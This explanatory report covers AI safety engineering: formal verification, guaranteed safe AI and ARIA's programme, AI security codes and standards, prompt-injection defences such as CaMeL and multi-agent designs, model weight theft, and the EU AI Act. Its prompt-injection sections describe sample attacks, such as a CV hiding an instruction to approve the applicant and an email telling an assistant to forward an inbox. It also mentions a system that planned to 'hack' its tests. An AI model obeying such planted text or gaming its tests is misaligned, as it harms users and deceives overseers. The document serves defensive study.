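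Proofs about networks that process pictures usually cover much less than the ACAS Xu proofs, which cover whole ranges of flight situations. A typical proof shows that no small change to the pixels of one picture could alter the network's answer. This rules out more changes than anyone could test, but the proof doesn't apply to the next picture. The ACAS Xu proofs can cover more because an engineer can write "the intruder is close" as a limit on a number, while nobody can write "this picture shows a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels.

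The verification tools can also be wrong, partly because many of their methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers. A counterexample close to the limit of a property may hold on one machine and not on another. The contest awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Under its earlier rules, two tools could in principle give opposite answers and both count as correct. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

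Language models are even harder to verify. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that even a small one, with a few billion adjustable numbers, is far too large for these tools to verify usefully. A more basic obstacle is that nobody can prove a false claim. As long as users can trick every language model into breaking its rules, nobody can prove that a model always follows them.

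### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting round this by leaving the AI as a black box and proving that its outputs are safe before anyone acts on them. The 17 researchers include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

The ACAS Xu proofs concern only what goes into a network and what comes out. What people want to know is whether two aircraft will collide, which also depends on how they fly and how well the sensors work. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask for three components:

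- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Take a drone that must never come within 200 metres of another aircraft. That is the specification. The world model has these assumptions:

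- Neither aircraft flies faster than 50 metres a second.
- The drone measures the distance once a second, with an error of at most 100 metres.
- The drone needs at most five seconds to turn and fly directly away at full speed.

Suppose the drone turns away as soon as it measures a distance of less than 1,000 metres to the other aircraft. One second earlier it measured at least 1,000, so the true distance was at least 900. The gap can shrink by at most 100 metres a second, so the two aircraft are still at least 800 metres apart when the turn begins and 300 metres apart when it ends. After that the other aircraft can't catch up. The drone therefore always meets its specification, whatever the other pilot does within the speed limit.

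This guarantee is conditional on four things:

1. The world model has to include whatever really happens. If the other aircraft flies at 150 metres a second, the two could collide.
2. The specification has to describe the harm that people care about. This one doesn't mention buildings, so the drone could meet it and still turn into a tower.
3. The verifier has to be free of errors that matter.
4. The drone has to run the software that the engineers verified, on hardware that works.

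Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the first condition. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε in each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose ε is one in a million for each second of flight. The chance that the model is wrong during an hour of flight could then be as high as one in 280. An error in the model doesn't always cause a crash, but one in 280 is millions of times higher than aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. A better proof would not lower the chance that the model is wrong. Engineers also have to estimate ε by comparing the model with real flights, so the rule of three applies again. To show that ε is below one in a million, they would need three million seconds of flying, or about 35 days, in which the model was never wrong.

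### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, doubts that anyone can build accurate enough models for the dangers that matter most. He points out that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they showed only that the program would run as designed, not that the craft would land safely. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a human body in detail and measuring a real one precisely enough to start the simulation. One of the most advanced simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell.

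Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. The drone's model, for instance, allows for every manoeuvre the other pilot could make below a certain speed, rather than predicting one, and the proof covers them all. They suggest modelling people in the same way, as a set of possible behaviours.

This answer works well when the possibilities are narrow, but a cautious model can also make a proof impossible. If the drone's engineers allow for aircraft that fly at 150 metres a second, turning away no longer works at any distance, because a faster aircraft could always catch up. The hospital has the same problem with its assistant's advice. A patient told to rest may rest, go to work or take a friend's antibiotics, and if the model allows all of these, nobody can prove the advice safe. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves use harmful chatbot advice as an example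 of something hard to specify, and some defenders of the approach accept that it is a poor fit for chatbots.

The first of their two further replies is that Dickson's objection applies to every method, because anyone who calls an AI system safe is assuming something about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is a fair point against people who rely on tests, because they assume that real use will resemble the tests. But some safeguards need much weaker assumptions. The hospital, for example, doesn't need to model how any drug works to block every prescription that lacks a doctor's approval.

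The other reply is that accurate models of the world must be possible, because an AI could only threaten humanity if it could carry out complicated plans reliably. This shows at most that such a model could exist inside a very capable AI. People would also have to check the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and understandable.

### Has the problem only moved?

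Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool that about a million developers use, and he wants formal methods to be one part of AI safety research. But he thinks guaranteed safe AI has "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong, and why it would or wouldn't.

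Hatfield-Dodds is especially critical of a related paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors. They proposed that machines that make DNA should require proof that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defenders answer that the machine need not predict what DNA does, because it could refuse any sequence that is not on a list approved by experts. Such a guard is much more practical, but its safety depends mostly on whether the listed sequences are safe.

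Moving a problem can still be useful if the new questions are easier to answer. The drone's engineers replaced "Is it safe?" with questions such as "How fast do aircraft fly here?", which an air-traffic controller could answer. For the hospital's advice, they would have to ask what the patient will do next and what will happen to their body, which is no easier than asking whether the advice is safe. Hatfield-Dodds's objection therefore holds for general-purpose assistants but is weaker for machines that work in simple, well-understood surroundings.

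### The missing engineering steps

Bloomfield and Rushby complain that AI safety frameworks ignore traditional engineering, but they make an exception for guaranteed safe AI. They still find only three of their eight steps in it: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verification. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, validation of the requirements or the assurance case, and they consider these the most important, difficult and failure-prone steps. They acknowledge that the missing steps may be implicit.

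Neither a proof nor extra testing would have prevented the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, because MCAS did what its specification required. Similarly, a verifier won't detect that a drone might hit a tower if neither the world model nor the specification includes towers, though a hazard analysis probably would.

The 2024 proposal answers this only in part. It requires the world model to cover every effect of the system that bears on the specification, and says that society should ideally decide together how much risk the specification allows. Both are sensible goals, whereas hazard analysis is a method for reaching them. Ammann's later *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan for a British research programme, comes closer. It calls for tools that help people state their requirements and show them hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

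This objection is easier to answer than Dickson's, because engineers can analyse the hazards before they write a specification. The drone's engineers could then add the towers to the model and the specification, and prove the result again.

### Britain's attempt to build it

The British programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which would let a powerful AI act only if a proof showed that the action met a specification. ARIA intended to try it on problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. It hoped success would help persuade the world to release powerful AI only with gatekeepers.

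ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In late 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to train AI models for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs.

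ARIA then called off the next round of work on physical systems such as energy networks. The programme was designed on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had shown this to be false. Nora Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely.

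The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is looking for teams to write security-critical software, largely with AI, and to prove its most important properties. A separate team will then attack each program. One possible product is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air-traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the internet.

There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter that could carry a crew. The proofs needed to verify software have been slow and expensive to write, and ARIA wants to find out whether AI can make them cheap.

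So far the programme has produced mainly groundwork, and it has not yet produced an AI system that runs under a proved guarantee. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists many theoretical studies, several of them finished, which should lead to a common language for world models, specifications and certificates. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply and built mathematical models of the process.

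ARIA set out to prove that powerful AI would act safely, but it now mainly uses AI to prove that other software is secure. The change is reasonable, but it means ARIA is working on a different question. Secure software would help protect the public from attackers, including those who use AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports such work but says it can't replace research on making AI itself safe. People will still want general-purpose AI for tasks that verified software does badly, and a tool that only gives advice becomes an agent if someone connects its output to a robot.

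### What AI-written proofs change

Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of the company's AI agents, directed by one researcher, took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026. A much simpler program checks every step, so people can accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, which is very useful for safety.

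It should also make many more proofs affordable. Ammann notes that the effort of verifying software has historically grown badly with its size. The hospital would probably never have paid experts to prove that its prescription system can't issue a drug without a doctor's approval, whatever messages the assistant sends. If agents can write that proof in a few days, it becomes a sensible precaution. (The same applies to rules about which data an agent may send where, a matter for secure design.)

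AI can help with physical systems too, because some certificates are much harder to find than to check. To prove that a power grid settles down after a disturbance, engineers can look for a quantity that is never negative and keeps falling until the grid is steady, like the energy of a marble rolling to rest in a bowl. Finding such a quantity may take a long search, which Ammann wants AI to do, but checking that it always falls takes far less work.

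Dalrymple expects proofs to be harder to cheat on than tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The program-writing system that planned to "hack" its tests could not have fooled a sound proof checker in the same way. But the system might still have proved something weaker than its users wanted, just as the pharmacist's limit of 1,000 mg was too weak to protect a child.

That risk is small with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Any mathematician can see that this is the right statement, and since the theorem is about numbers, it needs no model of the world. "No patient receives a dangerous medicine" is also short, but to make it precise the hospital has to define "dangerous" and find out what each patient takes.

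Agents could have proved, for instance, that the hospital's guard blocks every drug that conflicts with the patient's list of medicines. The proof would have been correct but would not have covered the medicines in the scanned letters.

Ammann recognises this problem. She writes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people have to examine those carefully. AI may be able to help with this too. An agent with access to the hospital's records might have noticed the scanned letters before the pharmacist did. But somebody would still have to judge whether it had found everything that mattered, and no proof can establish that.

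## Can AI systems be made secure by design?

A guard that misses one dangerous prescription in 100 may be good enough against accidental errors, but an attacker who finds a case it misses can use it every time. Security engineers therefore assume that an attacker will take control of some part of a system, and they design the rest so that the attacker gains as little as possible.

### Four principles older than AI

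Under the principle of least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access its job requires. A hospital's AI assistant, for example, needs to read only the record of the patient who has logged in. If it can read every record, an attacker who takes over one conversation may be able to read them all.

Separation of duties means that no person or program can complete a dangerous action alone. The hospital already does this by having the assistant draft prescriptions and a doctor approve them. But if the assistant runs under the doctor's account, it can approve its own drafts.

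A system with safe defaults does not act when something breaks or nobody has made a decision. If the guard can't load a patient's list of medicines, the request waits for a pharmacist. If the vendor adds a new tool to the assistant, the tool stays off until the hospital turns it on.

Finally, the hospital plans for an attacker getting past its defences. It keeps logs that the assistant can't alter, a switch that disconnects the assistant from its tools, and a copy of the last version that worked. Its staff also practise running the clinic by telephone.

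None of these precautions requires the model to behave well. In *Thinking about the security of AI systems* (2023), Martin R of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommended designing the whole system for security, for example by adding fixed rules that stop a model from taking damaging actions even when prompted to. These precautions limit the damage but can't remove it, because an assistant allowed to send records to family doctors can still send one to the wrong doctor.

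### The British code and the European standard

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) applies such principles to AI. It covers both developers of AI systems and the organisations that run them, such as the hospital. When the government consulted on the plan in 2024, 80% of the 123 responses supported it, according to DSIT, the ministry responsible.

The government wrote the code as a draft for an international standard. ETSI, a European standards body, published a technical specification based on the code in April 2025, and adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) as a full European standard that December. Both the code and the standard have 13 principles, which cover a system from design to disposal.

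| Stage | Principles | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1–4 | Train staff in AI security. Analyse threats, including poisoned training data. Give the system only the permissions it needs. Let people oversee it. |
| Development | 5–9 | List and protect data, models and prompts. Separate development from other work. Check suppliers. Record where training data came from. Write and test a recovery plan. Test security before release. |
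| Deployment | 10 | Tell users how the system uses their data, what its limits are and how it might fail. Help them after an incident. |
| Maintenance | 11–12 | Supply security updates. Log what the system and its users do, and look for anomalies. |
| End of life | 13 | Delete data and models securely. |

The code and the standard both use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. They require limiting the system's permissions and having a recovery plan, but only recommend being able to restore a known good version, using independent security testers, and retesting a major update as a new model. The hospital could therefore meet every requirement and still have no known good version to restore.

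The law firm Lewis Silkin doubts that the British code will stay voluntary in practice, because regulators and claimants are likely to consult it after an incident. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption gives buyers a common list of requirements to put in their contracts, though it does not make the standard law.

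The list is useful mainly because it assigns responsibilities. A developer that finds a threat it can't remove has to tell the hospital, and the hospital has to tell its users. But the standard rarely specifies how much protection is enough. For instance, it calls for "proportionate" protection of confidential models and leaves the developer to decide what that means. Neither document provides evidence that organisations following it suffer fewer breaches.

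The standard also requires developers and operators to build systems that withstand attacks on AI. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025. On the same day, the NCSC explained why one such attack may never be fully preventable.

### Why the database fix doesn't work for prompts

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Programs give databases commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a hospital web page lets staff search for a patient by surname, and the program builds its command by pasting in whatever the user types. If somebody types a piece of SQL instead of a surname, the database may run it and reveal or change every record.

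Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the surname separately. The database treats whatever it receives for the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command. This works for every possible input, including those that no tester has thought of.

It works because a database handles commands and data differently. A language model receives both as a single stream of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The hospital's instructions, the patient's question and a referral letter all enter the same stream, so there is no separate place for the letter. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

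Developers can make such attacks harder by marking outside text as data, trying to detect malicious text, or training models to give priority to instructions from the right source. David C thinks all of these impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He is most sceptical about blocking suspicious phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

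He concludes that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be fixed as thoroughly as database injection has been. The argument is convincing for current language models, but it would not apply to a model that kept instructions and data apart, which somebody might yet invent.

The evidence so far fits his view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

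Attackers can make up for a 0.5% success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt were independent, someone who sent the hospital 200 malicious letters would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Newer models have since replaced those in the competition and may resist attacks better, but the hospital would still need to know what happens when one of them fails.

### A deputy that anyone can confuse

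Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. It is like a hospital records clerk with keys to the archive whom a stranger persuades to fetch a file. The hospital can normally prevent this by making the clerk check what the stranger is allowed to see. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because nobody can rely on the model to make that check.

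He therefore advises designers to assume that an attacker who can get text into the model's input may be able to use any of its tools. Protection has to come mainly from ordinary code that limits what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. The hospital's rule that no prescription goes out without a doctor's approval is an example of such a limit, if the prescription system enforces it.

David C also likes a simple rule from an online discussion between two software developers. The rule is that when a model reads text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger who emails the hospital can't open patients' records, so a model that has just read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to open them either.

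This rule is easy to explain and enforce, but it is crude. If a family doctor's letter asks for a blood test before the appointment, a nurse has to order it, because the assistant loses the power to order tests once it has read an outside letter. The hospital might accept that for letters, but it would be harder to accept for an assistant whose whole job is to act on incoming mail.

Monitoring can catch some of the attacks that get through. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so repeated failed requests to the assistant's tools may be an early warning. David C says that if the remaining risk is intolerable, the task may be a poor use for a language model. He fears that developers will repeat the history of database injection, which they largely stopped only after a decade of breaches, when much of the web already relied on databases.

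### An email assistant that plans before it reads

Dropping privileges takes tools away from the whole model. A more precise defence divides the work between two models. The software developer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023, and researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed it into a system called CaMeL in 2025.

Suppose a hospital manager asks her email assistant to find a new physiotherapist's address in this week's emails and send him the staff rota. One of those emails comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward her whole inbox. An ordinary assistant reads the request and the emails in one stream, and might obey. With CaMeL, the process is as follows:

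1. A planning model reads the manager's request and a description of the available tools, but none of the emails. It writes a short program that fetches the emails, gets an address from them and sends the rota to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the emails and labels them as text from outside. The planning model never sees them.
3. A second model, the quarantined model, reads the emails and returns an address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
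4. The interpreter labels the address with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program derives from the address inherits these labels.
5. Before the rota goes out, the interpreter compares the labels with the hospital's policies. One policy might forbid sending staff documents to an address taken from an outside email.

The attacker's email may still manipulate the quarantined model, but the model can't forward the inbox because it has no tools and the program has no step for doing so. At worst, it can return a false value, such as the attacker's own address. Separating the models doesn't prevent that, so CaMeL also needs the labels and policies.

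The policy would also block the legitimate request in this example, because the physiotherapist's real address comes from an outside email too. The manager's assistant would need another way to proceed, such as looking up the address in the staff directory or asking the manager to confirm it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a very similar task to show how a plan can break a rule.

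CaMeL detects that a plan breaks a rule only when it reaches the forbidden step, and the earlier steps may already have taken time and money. CaMeLoT adds a check before anything runs. It converts the plan into a finite set of states, and a standard verification tool follows every path through them. If a path breaks a rule, the tool returns it as a counterexample and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The check can also cover the order of events, such as a rule that a doctor must approve a prescription before it is sent. CaMeL still has to check facts that can be known only while the plan runs, such as who has access to a file at that moment.

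Nikolaou and colleagues compared CaMeL and CaMeLoT on 97 ordinary office tasks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL completed 49 tasks and CaMeLoT 51. Both blocked the same 17 tasks, although none involved an attack. In another 22, neither system did what the user wanted because the plan was poor. A stronger model would probably plan better.

CaMeL protects an agent's actions but doesn't ensure that its reports are true. A malicious referral letter can't add a new action to the plan, but it can still lead the quarantined model to write a false summary for a doctor. The hospital could at least use CaMeL's labels to tell the doctor that the summary is based on an outside letter.

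### Why secure agents can make an insecure team

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents. The hospital might have one for email, one for the calendar and one for patients' files, and a coordinator that assigns their tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked whether such a team is secure when CaMeL protects each agent separately.

They adapted a well-known set of tests with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel, and 35 goals that an attacker might have. They divided the tools among two to four specialist agents and added a coordinator. For each of five models, they ran 949 attacked tasks under three conditions. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

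| Model | No CaMeL | Each agent defended separately | Origins tracked between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Separate defences stopped all but 0.2% of the 4,745 attacks. The nine or so that succeeded all exploited the same weakness. Each specialist agent treats a message from the coordinator as a trusted instruction, much as the coordinator treats the manager's request. If that message contains text that originally came from outside, the text has lost the label showing its origin, so the specialist trusts it too. The system can therefore follow an outsider's instructions even when every agent follows its own rules.

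Making each agent more careful would not remove this weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any such team with at least one source of untrusted text is vulnerable to it if each agent relies only on its own defences. Leveson's point that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its components, evidently applies to security too.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool has returned. The other carries data with its labels attached, and the receiving agent's planning model never reads this data. Outside text can then influence which planned steps an agent takes, but can't add new steps.

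None of the 949 attempts against each model succeeded, so by the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on each model's attack success rate is about 0.3%. That bound holds only if future attacks resemble those in the test, and attackers have every reason to invent others. The argument that outside text can't enter the instruction channel is therefore stronger evidence than the test results.

That argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every label correctly, but the existing interpreter can miss some indirect influences. The argument also covers only teams arranged as a tree, in which each agent takes orders from exactly one other. Agents that talk freely among themselves or share a memory would need a different design.

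### How much usefulness does security cost?

Many people want agents because they can improvise. CaMeL limits some of this flexibility because its planning model must choose every step before it sees any data. Suppose an agent booking an appointment finds a note that the patient needs a sign-language interpreter. An ordinary agent can add a step to book one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for it.

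Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much these defences reduced agents' success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks. Defending each agent separately lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Tracking origins between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two, bringing their total loss to about 14 points.

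Some of those failures could be dangerous in a hospital. In several cases, an agent couldn't find the data it was asked for and returned something close, such as data for a different period. The agent above it had fixed its plan in advance and carried on without noticing. In the hospital, an assistant might similarly ask for a patient's March kidney results, receive January's and draft a prescription from them. The security measure would then have created a new hazard, which the hospital would have to analyse like any other.

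Other defences have done worse. *INFUSE* (2026) tested two that limit what an agent may do, Progent and one modelled on CaMeL, and neither clearly improved security. Progent also reduced the agents' usefulness by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured, so an agent that completed 80 tasks without it would complete between 20 and 29 with it. The only added defence that clearly helped was training the model to resist attacks.

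The researchers say this finding applies only to their own versions of the defences, which they had to adapt for agents that work through a command line. A command line can do almost anything, so it may be much harder to control than a short list of tools. The result doesn't refute CaMeL, but buyers should ask for tests of the actual product rather than assume it is secure because it uses a good design.

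The UK code asks designers to consider functionality as well as security, and some researchers are trying to improve the trade-off. *APEX* (2026) explains that when an agent has a good reason to depart from a plan fixed in advance, the defence must either refuse, and fail the task, or judge the reason using information that an attacker may have written. Tracking where each value came from can help, because the system can then allow a change of plan based on trusted information and refuse one based on a stranger's email. But some defences that track origins reconstruct them from the agent's own activity, which the attacker may already have influenced.

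GPT-5.5's results in the table above are the best evidence for the objection. It resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on that test the defence could only make it less useful. If models keep improving, people may reasonably ask why they should accept a less useful agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues answer that the test used a fixed set of attacks, whereas participants in the public competition kept adapting theirs and successfully attacked every model included.

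This drawback is easier to accept for some actions than for others. A receptionist can make a blocked booking in a few minutes, but nobody can get back a patient's record once an attacker has it, and the same trick may work on the next thousand patients. It makes sense for the hospital to use strict controls where the assistant sends records, orders drugs or spends money, and looser ones where it only explains what a clinic does. Many of the strictly controlled tasks are also routine, so a planning model should be able to foresee most of their steps.

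No such compromise is available yet for agents that run open-ended projects. Their users want them to act on whatever they find, including text written by strangers, which is also what an attacker wants.

### Stealing the model itself

An attacker may steal a model rather than trick it. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored in files. Anyone with a copy of these files and enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters, monitoring or bans on abusive users. A safety case that relies on those safeguards therefore also assumes that nobody steals the weights.

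In a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out what it would take to protect AI model weights. The report identifies 38 distinct methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report defines five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. Level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 should stop organised criminals, and levels 4 and 5 are for state-backed attackers. At level 5, a developer could withstand a state that had made it a top target.

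These levels resemble the design basis of a nuclear reactor, because a developer has to specify the worst attack it intends to withstand. That makes them more informative than the code's standard of "proportionate" protection. They matter only for developers that keep their weights secret, since anyone can download a model whose weights are public.

Protecting a model's weights still leaves other ways to copy its abilities. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one and doesn't require access to the better model's weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The British code recommends limiting how fast customers can query a model, which should slow distillation.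 A later RAND report extends the five levels to the ideas behind the models, which are harder to protect than the weights because a researcher can reveal them in conversation.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. By December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 3 or just below it, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said this was far below what they would need against a state like China. Faisal (2026) summarises the newspaper's findings in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

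Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had made them without access to its internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But in its own August risk report, the company said that its security was not good enough for its more capable models. It also said that its current safeguards did not cover state attackers who exploit unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer could stop them.

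There is some reason to doubt even level 3. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in 2026. A company able to keep out organised criminals should not be easy for three researchers to break into. However, the break-in doesn't show that they could have copied the weights, which a developer should protect far better than its other systems.

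Secure-design principles also apply to protecting a model's weights from theft. A developer can limit who may touch the weights, require two people to approve any copy, and keep the files on machines that can send out data only slowly. Each step makes daily work harder for the developer's own researchers, while most of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks companies could do much more to protect their models and that governments should require it.

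## What do laws and official agreements require of developers?

Developers get most of the benefit from releasing a model quickly, while other people bear much of the harm if it is unsafe, which is the usual argument for regulating developers. By December 2026, the European Union had a broad law on AI, California and other states had laws on frontier models, and the White House had a voluntary agreement with six companies. The EU's law treats AI mainly as a product that might injure or wrong someone, while the American measures are mostly about catastrophes.

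### AI as a regulated product

The EU AI Act resembles the EU's laws on toys, lifts and medical devices, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets certain requirements and put a CE mark on it before selling it. AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), a copy of the original text, defines the company that sells an AI system under its own name as the "provider" and an organisation that uses the system as the "deployer". If the hospital buys its assistant from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The company that developed the underlying model has separate duties.

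What a provider has to do depends on how risky the system's use is:

- Some uses are illegal. For example, nobody may use AI to exploit people's age or disability in ways likely to cause them significant harm, or to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons.
- High-risk systems have to meet a long list of requirements.
- Chatbots and deepfakes come with a duty of openness. People have to know that they are talking to a machine or looking at a fake.
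- Most other systems, such as spam filters, have almost no duties under the Act.

Under the EU's AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside approval before sale. It is also high-risk if its use appears on a list that includes hiring, education, credit and policing. A provider can exempt a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that this exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. The European Commission tried to abolish the registration requirement in 2025, but the law firm Cooley reports that the EU's legislators refused.

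The requirements for high-risk systems cover much of what safety engineers would ask for. In the case of the hospital's assistant, they might mean the following:

| Requirement | What the vendor might have to do |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Look for foreseeable dangers, such as a missing blood thinner, reduce them, and repeat this throughout the assistant's life |
| Data | Use training and test data that represent the patients the assistant will advise |
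| Documentation and records | Describe the system in a technical file, and have the assistant log what it does so that someone can trace a bad prescription |
| Information for the deployer | Tell the hospital that the assistant is for adults only, and how accurate it is |
| Human oversight | Let doctors overrule the assistant or stop it, and help them avoid trusting it too readily |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | Keep errors to an appropriate level, and protect the assistant against attacks such as prompt injection |

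The word "appropriate" is vague. The Act does not specify how many dangerous answers are too many, which was Levy and Perl's complaint, and the vendor decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act also does not prescribe a method of hazard analysis, so a vendor could use STPA or hold a few workshops.

### The assistant goes to market

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets these requirements. Suppose a vendor wants to sell the assistant to hospitals across the EU once the rules for medical products apply. It would go through roughly these steps:

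1. The vendor classifies the assistant. Because it advises patients on their symptoms, it is probably a medical device. Software that guides diagnosis or treatment usually needs outside approval under medical-device law, and that makes it high-risk under the AI Act too. A version that only booked appointments would probably be neither.
2. The vendor builds the assistant to meet the requirements and compiles the technical file. It also sets up a quality management system, which means written procedures for such things as design, testing and complaints.
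3. The vendor applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to certify products. The notified body checks the medical-device rules and the AI requirements together. It can examine the test data, ask for more tests or run its own.
4. If the notified body is satisfied, the vendor declares that the assistant conforms to the law, adds the CE mark and starts selling.
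5. The vendor keeps monitoring the assistant in use and reports serious incidents.
6. If the vendor makes a substantial change, it has to repeat the assessment.

The third step could be difficult because the vendor doesn't own the model. As a last resort, a notified body can ask to examine a system's trained model and its parameters, but this vendor may have only an online connection to another company's computers, in which case it has no copy of the model to hand over.

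Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment. A change is substantial if it alters the system's purpose, or if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects whether the system meets the requirements. When a developer replaces the model underlying a vendor's assistant, the vendor therefore has to find out whether the assistant still meets the requirements. The rule is sensible and should lead vendors to ask for advance notice of updates, but a vendor that doesn't retest may wrongly conclude that nothing important has changed.

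Providers of many high-risk systems assess the systems themselves, without a notified body. These systems include software for ranking job applicants and systems for schools, lenders and the police. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, which sometimes need an outside assessment. For most of the listed uses, the CE mark is therefore the provider's own claim that the system meets the requirements. It is still stronger than the voluntary checklist of 2020, because authorities can demand the technical file and fine a provider whose claim is false.

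### Late standards and later deadlines

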